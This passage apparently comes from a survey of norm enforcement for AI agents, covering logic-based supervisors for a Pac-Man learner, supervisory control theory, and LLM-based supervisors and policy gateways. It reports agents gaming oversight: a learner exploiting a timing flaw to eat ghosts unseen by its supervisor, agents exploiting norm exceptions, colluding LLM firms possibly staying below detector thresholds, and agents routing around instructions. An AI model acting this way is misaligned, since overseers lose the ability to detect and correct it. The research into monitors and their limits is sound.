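| Red light, safe to turn | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Red light, pedestrian too close | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| Red light, safe to turn, sign | blocked | blocked | allowed |

A designer can add the sign without changing the other rules or retraining the agent. But the prover can only check what follows from the rules, not whether they express the norm correctly. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) describes a second version of the supervisor that assumes each action has happened and looks for obligations that would go unfulfilled. This version can handle obligations that the original could not, such as one that any of several actions would fulfil. At first, however, it wrongly treats the permitted right turn as a violation, because turning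 right strictly counts as proceeding, proceeding is a violation, and the permission does not change that.

Neufeld solves this by letting the permission block the conclusion that the car turned right. This produces the correct verdict on the red light, but the supervisor could then miss other violations, such as turning into a bus lane, because it no longer concludes that the car turned.

### Results in the game

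Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor in a maze with 97 food pellets and two randomly moving ghosts, one blue and one orange. The agent had learned to hunt scared ghosts. Each row of the table covers 100 games.

| Norm | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0 | 0 |
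| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts, avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0 | 0.88 |

Under the full ban, the average score fell by 292 points. The agent had been eating 1.7 ghosts per game, worth 340 points, so it seems to have played about as well as before in other respects. The differences in games won are small enough to be due to chance.

The perfect compliance in the second row did not hold in a longer test of 1,000 games, reported in Neufeld's dissertation. The agent ate 43 ghosts under the same norm, still about 97% fewer than an agent without a supervisor. According to the supervisor's records, all of these violations happened when no compliant action was available, usually because Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. Neufeld proved that the supervisor can run out of compliant actions in only one other situation, when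 a ghost traps Pac-Man in a dead end.

The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it does nothing to keep Pac-Man out of such traps. A designer can study the records and add norms that keep it out, as Neufeld and colleagues did for the last row of the table. But these norms can make the agent play worse. In the dissertation, when Pac-Man was banned from entering the cells with power pellets, the ghosts never became scared, so it ate none of them. It also won only 13.9% of its games. The agent had learned to play without the ban and kept trying to go through the blocked cells. When the supervisor removed its top-ranked move, the next one was sometimes to stop, and it could stand there until a ghost caught it. A wider ban covered areas that contained food, so Pac-Man could not win.

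Checking was fast in this small world. The supervisor rarely needed more than 50 rules, and the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average.

### Choosing the least bad action

If no action complies, the supervisor gives each one a score:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

To calculate an action's score, the supervisor supposes that the agent ought to take the action, then counts the rules that apply and the rules that this supposition defeats. It sends the agent the action with the highest score, and if several are tied, the agent chooses among them. This took about 46 milliseconds on average, because the prover has to run again for each action.

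The score can account for contrary-to-duty obligations, which state what an agent should do once it has broken another norm. Neufeld added the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In one recorded case where Pac-Man was trapped, the supervisor had rated stopping, going west and going east as equally bad. With the new norm, going west or east broke two norms and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

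A designer can use the same method to protect one ghost more than the other. Neufeld kept the ban on eating ghosts and added a ban on eating the blue one, so that eating it broke two norms. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man then ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 and 20 without the second ban. The added norm may not explain the whole difference, because in a similar test from 2022 that gave neither ghost priority, Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 41 orange ones.

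Counting rules makes the result depend on how the designer writes them. A norm that takes three rules to express can outweigh a more important norm that takes one. This could not happen with the ranked policies of Harmon and colleagues.

### Turning the verdict into a punishment

A supervisor that only filters actions can't teach the agent to plan. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose shortest route uses a private road that it isn't allowed to enter. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, and the car has to turn back, although it could have chosen a legal route from the start. If the street leading to the entrance is one-way, the car may have no legal move left.

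In the 2022 variant, the supervisor therefore judges the agent's actions during training instead of blocking them. The agent receives its usual reward for the task and a second, separate reward:

R(s, a) = −1 if the prover can derive that action a is prohibited in state s, and 0 otherwise

This is multi-objective learning. The agent keeps two Q-values for each action. Q_task estimates future points, and Q_norm estimates future violations as a negative number. Neufeld tried two ways of combining them. One adds them as Q_task + w · Q_norm, where the weight w sets the importance of the norms. The other is lexicographic. The agent first keeps only the actions with the highest Q_norm, then picks the one with the highest Q_task among these.

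Suppose one action has a Q_task of 100 and a Q_norm of −0.5, and another has 60 and 0. If Q_norm has a weight of 10, the sums are 95 and 60, so the agent takes the riskier action. With a weight of 100, the sums are 50 and 60, so it takes the safer one. A lexicographic agent takes the safer action however high the other action's Q_task is.

Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment does not affect which policies are the most compliant. Doubling it doubles every Q_norm and leaves their order unchanged. A lexicographic agent avoids Besanson's problem of gains that outweigh any penalty. An agent that adds the two values still has that problem unless the designer finds a large enough weight w, which exists if a fully compliant policy exists.

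Giving the norms strict priority can also stop an agent from acting. In the large maze, the agent estimated its Q-values with a simplified formula instead of storing one for every state. The lexicographic version stayed in its starting position, where it ran no risk of eating a ghost.

### Filtering compared with training

Neufeld compared filtering and training in the large maze and in a small one with 15 cells and one ghost. For the large maze, the training results come from the agent that adds its two values. In the small maze, both ways of combining the values produced the same behaviour. Each figure comes from 1,000 games.

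| Method | Won, small maze | Average score, small maze | Ghosts eaten per game, small maze | Won, large maze | Average score, large maze | Ghosts eaten per game, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 | 90.8% | 1,545.9 | 1.669 |
| Filtering | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216.4 | 0.043 |
| Training | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 | 91.9% | 1,228.4 | 0.034 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 | 90.4% | 1,204.5 | 0.021 |

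Filtering stopped all violations in the small maze but ruined the agent's play. The agent had learned to win partly by eating the ghost, and it had few safe places to go when the supervisor blocked that move. Training repaired the agent's play, but it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. With both methods together, the agent complied almost perfectly and won more games than the agent with no norms.

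The differences are smaller in the large maze. The gap between 43 ghosts with filtering and 34 with training could easily be chance, but the drop from 43 to 21 with both methods is less likely to be. Training can help here because the agent learns to avoid some of the situations where a filter can only choose the least bad action.

Filtering has a clear advantage when the norms change. Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. With filtering, the agent ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. An agent trained under the new norms still avoided both. Its formula for estimating Q-values counted nearby ghosts but did not record their colour, so it could not learn a norm that depended on colour. Once Neufeld added colour to the formula, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts but also 20 orange ones. A trained agent also needs retraining after every change, whereas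 a filter applies the new norms at the next move.

Training can also make an agent worse at complying with its norms. In one of the dissertation's experiments, the filter was active while the agent learned, but the agent was not punished for violations. After training, it ate 138 ghosts in 1,000 games with the filter still on, and the supervisor recorded no violations. The agent had found a flaw in the game. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment, the game makes the ghost scared before it determines which one eats the other. The supervisor checks the move beforehand, when the ghost is not yet scared, so it detects no violation. This had happened occasionally by accident in earlier tests, but now the agent had learned to do it because it earned points. A ban on entering the pellet's cell stopped this, and the agent still won 81.2% of its games in this maze.

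*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies a related problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms much as other agents game their rewards. The agent could do this by exploiting exceptions. For example, an agent allowed to speed only in an emergency could learn to cause emergencies. Each action would pass the check on its own, so a supervisor would also need to consider how the exception came to apply.

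A fixed punishment doesn't distinguish between minor and serious violations either. Neufeld tested this with a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, must negotiate by giving up its goods. On the test map, it had to pass through a dangerous area. With filtering, it gave up its goods when attacked. After training with punishments, it fought, because the supervisor had punished both responses equally and fighting let it keep the goods.

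Neufeld solved this by also recording how many norms each action violates and using that number to break ties. The merchant then negotiated. On another map, it entered a dangerous area because the detour would have forced it through two others. Its first priority was to minimize the expected number of violations over the whole journey. That suits minor rules, but for some norms a designer may not want an agent to commit one violation now to prevent two later.

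### Removing only what must go

Control engineers can deal with traps in advance by using supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham developed for systems such as factory machinery. A computer can derive a supervisor from a model of the system and a specification of acceptable behaviour. In the classical theory, the supervisor only enables or disables events, and the system determines which enabled event occurs (Reniers and Cai, 2024). Reniers and Cai's extension, presented in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, also lets the supervisor force certain events.

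Some events are uncontrollable, meaning the supervisor can't disable them, so it has to block earlier actions that could lead to an unacceptable one. The aim is a maximally permissive supervisor, which blocks only what it must to guarantee the specification.

*Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) gives the example of an agent that delivers an express parcel from a warehouse to a café. The agent takes road *i* to a first junction, where it can choose between two routes. It can take road *a* to a second junction and then either road *b1* or *b2* to the café. Or it can take road *c* to a different junction, where bad weather or roadworks may delay the parcel, and then road *d* to the café. The specification requires that the agent deliver the parcel and that an express parcel never be late.

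No norm prohibits road *c*, but the supervisor has to block it because it can't prevent a delay once the agent has taken that road. It lets the agent choose between *b1* and *b2* because both are acceptable. A supervisor that looked only one action ahead would have let the agent take road *c*.

Banihashemi and colleagues describe a supervisor by the set of complete action sequences it allows. The set is controllable if, whenever an uncontrollable action could occur partway through a sequence, the set includes a sequence that continues after that action. The maximally permissive supervisor allows every sequence that belongs to a controllable set whose sequences all meet the specification. The union of all such sets is also controllable, so there is always exactly one largest set.

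However, that set may be empty. If every route to the café risked a delay, the supervisor could not guarantee the specification, and the theory provides no way to identify the least bad route. It also takes no account of how likely a violation is. In Pac-Man, such a supervisor would have to block a power pellet whenever the ghosts could trap Pac-Man afterwards, however unlikely that was. The agent that won 13.9% of its games under a ban on power pellets suggests how much such a guarantee can reduce performance.

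### Building a supervisor at two levels

Searching every possible sequence of detailed actions soon becomes impractical. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore describe the same agent at two levels. At the high level, the delivery agent can take route A, B, C or D or deliver the parcel, and a delay may occur. Each of these stands for one or more detailed sequences:

| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
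| Route A | road i, then road a |
| Route B | road b1 or road b2 |
| Route C | road i, then road c |
| Route D | road d |
| Deliver | unload, then get a signature |
| Delay | bad weather or roadworks |

A computer first works out the maximally permissive supervisor for the high level, which allows route A, then route B, then delivery. It then finds the most permissive way to carry out each step. For route B, it keeps both roads. It never has to examine road *c* in detail, because the high-level supervisor has already excluded route C.

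Working step by step can greatly reduce the computation. If a plan has ten high-level steps and each has three detailed versions, there are 3^10, or 59,049, complete detailed plans, but only 30 versions of individual steps to consider. This part of the computation can also happen while the agent is acting.

Banihashemi and colleagues prove that the result allows exactly the same behaviour as a supervisor built directly at the low level, on several conditions:

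- The high-level description must be accurate. A high-level action is possible exactly when the agent can carry out some detailed version of it, with matching results.
- The agent must complete one high-level action before starting another. It must also be clear from a completed detailed sequence which high-level action it was.
- The supervisor must be able to block the same choices at both levels.

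The last condition is easy to break. Suppose the high-level actions are "send a courier who arrives on time" and "send a courier who arrives late", and the high-level supervisor allows only the first. In the detailed version, both begin with sending the courier, and the supervisor cannot control what happens next. It can only block both or neither, so it cannot enforce the high-level restriction.

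Banihashemi and colleagues leave open how to check this condition for a given agent. They mostly assume complete information about the starting situation. Agents that learn new facts as they act would need a more complex method. The study contains proofs but no experiments, so it does not show how much time the method saves in practice.

Unlike the hierarchy of Zhang and colleagues, this one consists of two descriptions of a single agent.

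### From one agent to many

Neufeld's supervisor and that of Banihashemi and colleagues each handle one agent at a time. The ghosts in Pac-Man are part of the environment, and no supervisor checks whether they comply with norms. If norms apply to each agent's actions separately, a designer can give every agent its own supervisor. Ten agents with five actions each would then need only 50 checks per round.

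Some norms depend on what agents do together, such as a rule that only one train may be in a tunnel. Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10, or nearly 10 million, combinations of actions. At 1.1 milliseconds per combination, checking them all would take about three hours per round. A supervisor for many agents therefore needs a way to check only the combinations relevant to the norms.

*Norm Enforcement as Supervisory Control* (Dastani, Sardina and Yazdanpanah, 2017) connects supervisory control directly to multi-agent systems by showing how to model three well-known types of norm enforcement with supervisory control techniques. A computer can then construct the enforcement mechanism automatically, but only for certain systems and norms, including some fairly complex ones.

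Alechina, Bulling and colleagues point out in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* that a norm may be enforceable in theory but not in practice, because a supervisor that must decide while agents are acting may have time to look only a few steps ahead. In the delivery example, looking two steps ahead is enough to recognise the danger of road *c*. If the delay came five steps later, a supervisor with a lookahead of two would notice it only when it was too late to turn back.

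Yan (2024) notes that a single controller also has limits when enforcing written norms in large systems. *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) studies how to divide the work among several controllers. Local supervisors then have to produce the same behaviour as one ideal supervisor for the whole system, which Komenda and Masopust call the main challenge in controlling systems with many components.

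In the tunnel example, a central supervisor can let either train enter and hold back the other. If each train has its own supervisor and the two can't communicate, each supervisor has to treat the other train as uncontrollable. To guarantee that the trains never meet, both supervisors must keep their trains out, although one could safely go through. If both let their trains enter, the trains may collide. The supervisors need to share information or follow a norm that decides in advance which train goes first, such as one that gives priority to the westbound train.

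A joint norm may also not specify which agents to stop. In Yu's bar, a maximally permissive supervisor would let in the first 540 agents and block the rest, so an agent's freedom to enter would depend on when it arrived. A designer who considers this unfair needs another norm to allocate the places. To enforce any norm, the supervisor also needs reliable facts about every agent, which self-reports may not provide. Neufeld's supervisor avoids this problem by reading the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts directly from the game.

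Alcaraz instead gives one learning agent several advisers. Each adviser represents a stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police, and gives arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. A reasoning program determines which arguments prevail, and the agent learns from the result. The design addresses disagreement about what the norms require, which a system with many agents would also have to resolve, but it does not coordinate the actions of several agents.

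## Supervisors built from language models

Neufeld's supervisor needs norms written in formal logic and facts that a program has extracted from the game. A language model can read a rule in ordinary English and a record of what an agent did, then judge whether the agent followed the rule. This lets it supervise work that is hard to describe in formal logic, such as customer service, but there is no proof that it will interpret the rule or the record correctly.

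When the agents are language models, reporting, synthesis and guidance are all done in text. A subordinate's report is a transcript of its work or a summary it writes, and synthesis is the supervisor's reading of that report. Guidance may be an instruction, an approval, a refusal or an escalation to a higher level or a human. The subordinate usually receives guidance in its prompt, the text it works from, and the guidance lasts only while it stays there or in the agent's stored notes. The subordinate's learning rate doesn't change, because it isn't learning as a Q-learner does.

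*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) stays close to the founding experiments. Every ten time steps, a language model reads a summary of a simulated population, including its size, the type of network and the agents' average willingness to cooperate. The model then writes a policy for influencing the agents. The system adds variants of this policy and some deliberately adversarial candidates to make a pool of six, discards those that break hard constraints, and picks the best of the rest after subtracting penalties. The paper's hard and soft constraints limit the supervisor, whereas Zhang's rules and suggestions limit the subordinates.

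Other designs supervise a single team's work. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supervisor reads each agent's output before the next agent receives it, and can send it back with feedback. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a critic with read-only access to the application checks an agent's work against the application's current state, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. If the critic finds a mistake, it sends the agent a critique and a corrected next step.

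To secure compliance, a supervisor has to detect violations and give guidance that changes what the subordinate does afterwards. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### One architecture, step by step

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built a supervisor for teams of agents that search the web, run code and answer questions. It works in four steps:

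1. A simple program, with no language model, checks each exchange between an agent and another agent, a tool or a memory store. It looks for errors, repetitive or wasteful behaviour, and very long tool outputs.
2. If it finds one, it alerts the supervisor, which is a language model. The supervisor receives the team's task, the agent's part of it, the agent's recent actions and a summary of its latest step. To diagnose wasteful behaviour, it can also see what the whole team has done.
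3. The supervisor chooses a response from a short list that depends on the problem.
4. The agent continues with the supervisor's hint or corrected information.

| Problem | Possible responses |
|---|---|
| Error | Correct the information, give guidance, or run a verification |
| Wasteful behaviour | Approve it or give guidance |
| Very long output | Correct the information |

If an agent keeps paging down through a long document, the supervisor can add a hint to search for a keyword instead, or approve the paging if there is no better way. To run a verification, the supervisor calls in another agent to check facts or debug code.

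The agent can ignore this supervisor's guidance, just as agents can ignore Zhang's suggestions. None of the earlier systems corrects the information an agent reads. When this supervisor does so, it replaces the original with its own version, so the agent cannot compare the two.

Lin and colleagues tested the supervisor on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools. The team of agents answered 50.9% of the questions correctly at the first attempt, both with and without the supervisor. With it, the team used about 30% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. It also answered two more of the hardest questions correctly, but two fewer of medium difficulty.

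The experiment measured efficiency, not compliance, and none of the three triggers is a norm violation. A designer could add a trigger for violations, but a simple filter can detect an error message far more easily than a breach of confidentiality, and the supervisor never sees a breach that the filter misses.

### What written reports leave out

A supervisor that reads summaries depends on what its subordinates include. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) measured how often important facts were lost. Their agents checked bank customers under anti-money-laundering rules. In one arrangement, a single agent handled the whole case. In another, three agents worked in sequence, each seeing only the previous agent's summary. In the third, a coordinator assigned work to subagents and saw only their written reports.

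The table covers tasks in which a fact had to pass through two handovers to reach the agent that needed it. It shows how many of the facts agents discovered were then lost.

| Model | Single agent | Sequence | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

The single agent loses no information because it does not report to another agent. The more capable model wrote much better summaries, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

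A missing fact can make a supervisor too lenient or too strict. In one task, a subagent using the weaker model found a company's hidden owner but left this out of its report, so nobody checked the owner against the sanctions list. In another, a customer had the same name as a politically exposed person (someone whose public position calls for extra checks). The subagent found that their dates of birth and nationalities didn't match, but the coordinator didn't have this information and escalated the innocent customer's case.

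The agents completed only 8 of the 596 main runs successfully and within the rules, so the study is better evidence of where facts disappear than of how often a working system would break a rule. Li and Wang suggest specifying what a report must contain. The designer of Zhang's system fixed this in advance, whereas a language model selects what to include each time it writes a report.

### Passing cases up through levels

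*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges medical agents in up to three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. One agent selects the expertise a case needs, and another assigns the selected agents to tiers. Each reviewing agent reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence from 0 to 1, its reasoning, and whether it recommends escalation.

The agents in a tier can discuss the case. If any of them recommends escalation, or if they agree on it together, the case can go to the next tier. The agents there may accept it or send it back with feedback. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and gives the answer.

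The table compares this system with alternatives that all used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher scores are better. "One model in all roles" means a single agent simulated the different tiers.

| Benchmark | Single model | One model in all roles | Best alternative | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to risky medical prompts | 48.5 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions on health and safety | 90.8 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
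| Medical triage | 53.2 | 55.1 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| Resistance to harmful text and images | 84.7 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

The tiered system scored highest on each of these benchmarks, but its leads on the second and fourth were smaller than the variation between runs. Results on a fifth benchmark are hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues describe a lower score as safer but treat the highest score as the best.

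Safety fell most when Kim and colleagues removed the agents in the lowest tier. Putting the strongest models in that tier and weaker ones above worked almost as well as using the strongest models everywhere. The lowest tier's importance makes sense because an upper tier can't correct a mistake in a case it never receives.

The system often referred cases for human review even when its agents were confident. It had rated most of the referred cases with confidence above 0.9 as high or critical risk, so referral depended on risk as well as uncertainty. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

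The benchmarks score only final answers, so they don't show how many mistakes the upper tiers detected. They also don't test whether feedback on one case improves an agent's handling of the next. Guidance can clearly help within a case, but these results can't separate its effect from the effect of having more agents consider the question.

### A manager for a shopkeeping agent

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a supervisor had to change another agent's behaviour over many weeks. Claudius, an agent built on the Claude model, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase it lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief-executive agent called Seymour Cash to supervise Claudius.

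Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius reported to Cash in a Slack channel and asked it to approve financial decisions. Cash also announced a minimum profit margin of 50%, a prescribed rule that Claudius had reason to break, though not for its own profit. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to treat customers like friends.

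After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved roughly eight out of nine. Its guidance changed the form of the leniency, but it is less clear that it reduced the total cost.

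The shop became more profitable, but Anthropic had also upgraded the models, tools and instructions, and there was no comparable shop without a manager. Anthropic suggests that the business may have improved in spite of Cash. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more than Cash did.

Cash could also miss a violation that it was willing to correct. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to accept. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

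Cash and Claudius sometimes used their supervisory channel to exchange messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night. Anthropic later curbed this with firmer prompts. The *Wall Street Journal* also tested the shop in its newsroom. According to To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, and reporters staged a boardroom coup against Cash.

### Written prohibitions compared with sanctions

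*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of governing agents under otherwise similar conditions, whereas Project Vend had no control group. Two language models each ran a firm in a simulated market with two products. Each round, they chose how much of each product to make, and higher total output lowered prices. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but both could profit if each left one product to the other. The norm against dividing the market in this way is therefore a prescribed rule.

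In the first condition, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts contained a fixed text that prohibited collusion and warned that someone might be monitoring them. The third added an institution that worked as follows:

1. A program looked for signs of collusion in public market data, such as firms changing output together or one firm dominating a product.
2. When the signs passed fixed thresholds, the program opened a case.
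3. A second program checked a public rulebook and applied the permitted response. This could be a warning, a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profits, or a temporary ban from the market.
4. Each firm's next prompt stated its status, any fines, how to recover, and the other firm's status.

Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by behaving well for two rounds in a row. To qualify for relief, they had to keep market concentration below a limit that corresponds to one firm having about 77% of a product's sales.

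Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times, with three models used alone or in pairs. They rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised than independent profit-seekers would.

| Outcome | No rules | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
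| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The institution reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written prohibition had mixed effects. It lowered the average rating for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40, but the rating for GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The detector triggered 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. These counts don't show its accuracy, because the study reports no independent check of which cases were correct. The detector also relied on much the same measures of concentration and specialisation that determined the final ratings. Firms might therefore learn to stay just below its thresholds, a danger that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. An institution could also get evidence by letting agents report one another, as in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026).

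The evidence that the institution changed behaviour is much stronger, but it does not show how much the fines contributed, because the institution's notices also reminded firms of their status every round and advised them to diversify. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would have separated these effects. The experiment also did not test whether collusion would return if the institution were removed partway through.

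The programs that detected violations and imposed sanctions contained no language model. The study is therefore good evidence that an outside institution can influence language-model agents, but not that another language model could serve as that institution.

### How readily agents follow a supervisor

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave the supervisor's job to language models. In each round of their game, five agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents. If everyone contributed everything, each agent would end with 32 tokens. But a contributor got back only 0.32 of each token it put in, so each agent gained by contributing nothing.

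One agent acted as manager, saw every contribution, and could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishments. Each token spent took 3 from the offender. An agent gained 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20 of its own, and a 5-token punishment took away 15. The manager could therefore make free-riding unprofitable for only two of the four workers in a round.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement restored cooperation among Grok 3 agents and partly restored it among Qwen Plus agents. Another of their experiments suggests that communication explains much of the change. The table shows how often agents contributed any amount.

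| Condition | Grok | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No communication or manager | 16% | 0% |
| Communication, no manager | 95% | 62% |
| Communication and manager | 100% | 56–76% |

The manager added little for Grok beyond what communication had achieved. For Qwen, the result depended on whether the manager was permanent, elected or replaced each round. Qwen agents kept promising contributions they didn't make. Each condition had only five trials, so small differences may be due to chance. The manager could see every contribution, so the study tested the manager's influence but not its ability to detect violations.

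*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also studied influence alone. It gave six models 210 workplace tasks in which an agent could leak information, damage something or do the work badly. A simulated human user acted as supervisor and sent prewritten messages. Supportive messages encouraged agents to get approval and take reversible steps, while adverse messages pressed them to act before checking or to disclose restricted material.

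With neutral messages, agents behaved unsafely in 26.7% of runs. Based on the reported differences, the rate was about 15% with a supportive supervisor and 57% with an adverse one. In the adverse condition, obeying the supervisor often meant breaking the rule, so an agent that readily follows its supervisor is safe only if the supervisor gives good instructions.

Supportive guidance also had limits. When other agents encouraged shortcuts, the unsafe rate under a supportive supervisor rose by 38.9 percentage points, to about 54%. When Luo and colleagues added a supportive supervisor and cautious peers for agents whose memories favoured unsafe behaviour, the unsafe rate rose by 14.5 points, and the experiment doesn't show why.

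An agent can also follow an instruction without achieving the instruction's purpose. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), some agents owned resources that other agents wanted changed. When instructed to send such requests only through an administrator, agents stopped asking the owners directly, but the owners could still see the requests in a shared channel and acted on them. An instruction to change only what an agent's own task required stopped the owners from making these changes, and they still completed all their own tasks.

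### When supervisor and subordinate share a model

Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, and Anthropic gives this as one reason Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius. A supervisor can share mistakes and dispositions with its subordinate, and the two problems need different remedies.

Suppose a subordinate wrongly judges 10% of actions to be acceptable, and its supervisor makes the same kind of mistake equally often. If the mistakes are independent, both agents miss the problem in only 1% of cases. If they always coincide, both miss it in 10%, and the supervisor adds nothing. In general, the probability that both are wrong is

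p · q + ρ · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q))

where p and q are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.25, the result is 3.25%, more than three times the rate for independent supervisors.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between models' written judgments of the same claims. It also tests probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Two probes wrongly agreed on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for written judgments. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28. The models judged fixed claims, and errors may coincide more often when one model reviews another's work.

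Choosing a supervisor from another company may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that model judges favour models similar to themselves, and that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

A supervisor with all the facts can still fail to correct an agent if the two share a disposition. Cash could see that Claudius was asking to treat a customer leniently, but it was usually inclined to be lenient too. Better records would have helped with the onion contract, but not with this shared leniency. A critic that checks the state of an application can catch a factual mistake, but correcting leniency requires a different supervisor, a firm rule or a different incentive.

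The study by Seyedin and colleagues offers some evidence that the supervisor's model affects how workers behave. Qwen workers contributed in 56–76% of rounds when their supervisor was also Qwen, and in 91–95% when it was Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. The workers' own model also mattered, since Claude and Grok workers always contributed, even under a Qwen supervisor. How much they gave still depended on the supervisor's model. Claude workers contributed 10 tokens on average under Qwen, but almost 20 under Claude or Grok.

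Supervision can help even when the agents share a model. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tiered medical system raised the triage score from 53.2 to 62.0, while a single agent simulating all the roles reached only 55.1. Separate agents may notice different things because they have different instructions and don't all start from the same reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the tiered system's final agent also received worked examples.

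### Policy controls in commercial products

Companies now sell controls that enforce policies without relying on the agent's own judgment. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, released one for general use in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that a gateway intercepts each request an agent makes to use a tool, checks it against the customer's policies, and allows or denies access.

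This works much like Neufeld's filter for Pac-Man. Once a customer attaches a policy, AWS says, the gateway blocks every tool request that the policy does not explicitly permit. Customers can describe policies in ordinary language or write them in Cedar, a language for access rules. According to the AWS documentation, the check runs outside the agent's code and is deterministic, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. An agent can't get an exception from the gateway by persuasion, the way customers got discounts from Claudius. Like Neufeld's prover, though, the gateway can't check whether a policy expresses what its author meant.

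Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane covers more stages of an agent's work, letting developers place controls on the user's input, the agent's tool calls, the tools' responses and the final output. According to Microsoft, the underlying policy engine combines fixed rules, classifiers and judgments by language models. These methods suit different norms. A fixed rule can block every payment above a certain amount, but deciding whether a message is misleading requires judgment, which brings back the risk that the supervisor shares the agent's blind spots.

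Developers have often scattered such controls across prompts, application code and other software. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification, an open standard for placing controls at the points where an agent could fail. Microsoft describes its main component, a portable file, as a common way for developers to state how a system should evaluate and enforce policies. The company also released ASSERT, a tool for testing agents against an organisation's own policies, because a written policy does not show whether the controls work.

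For a rule about a tool request, the gateway detects and blocks a forbidden request in the same step. This does not ensure that the agent behaves differently afterwards. It may still pursue the same goal by a permitted route, much as the resource owners found a way around the administrator. AWS's guarantee also covers only tool requests that pass through its gateway.

A control that checks every request can still miss some violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes cases where a user's request seems reasonable, but the facts that make it a violation are held elsewhere in the organisation. For example, sending a document to a colleague may be allowed or forbidden depending on where the document came from, what it is for and who the recipient is. A gateway can enforce the rule only if it has access to those facts.

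## Enforcement by peers without a hierarchy

Agents often know things about one another that a gateway or supervisor can't see. A trader knows which partner took its goods and delivered nothing in return, and a marketing agent reads its rivals' posts. In flat enforcement, agents use this knowledge to enforce norms on one another. They can report violations, punish offenders themselves, or track reputations and avoid agents with bad ones. These measures matter mainly for prescribed rules, since agents mostly follow conventions without enforcement.

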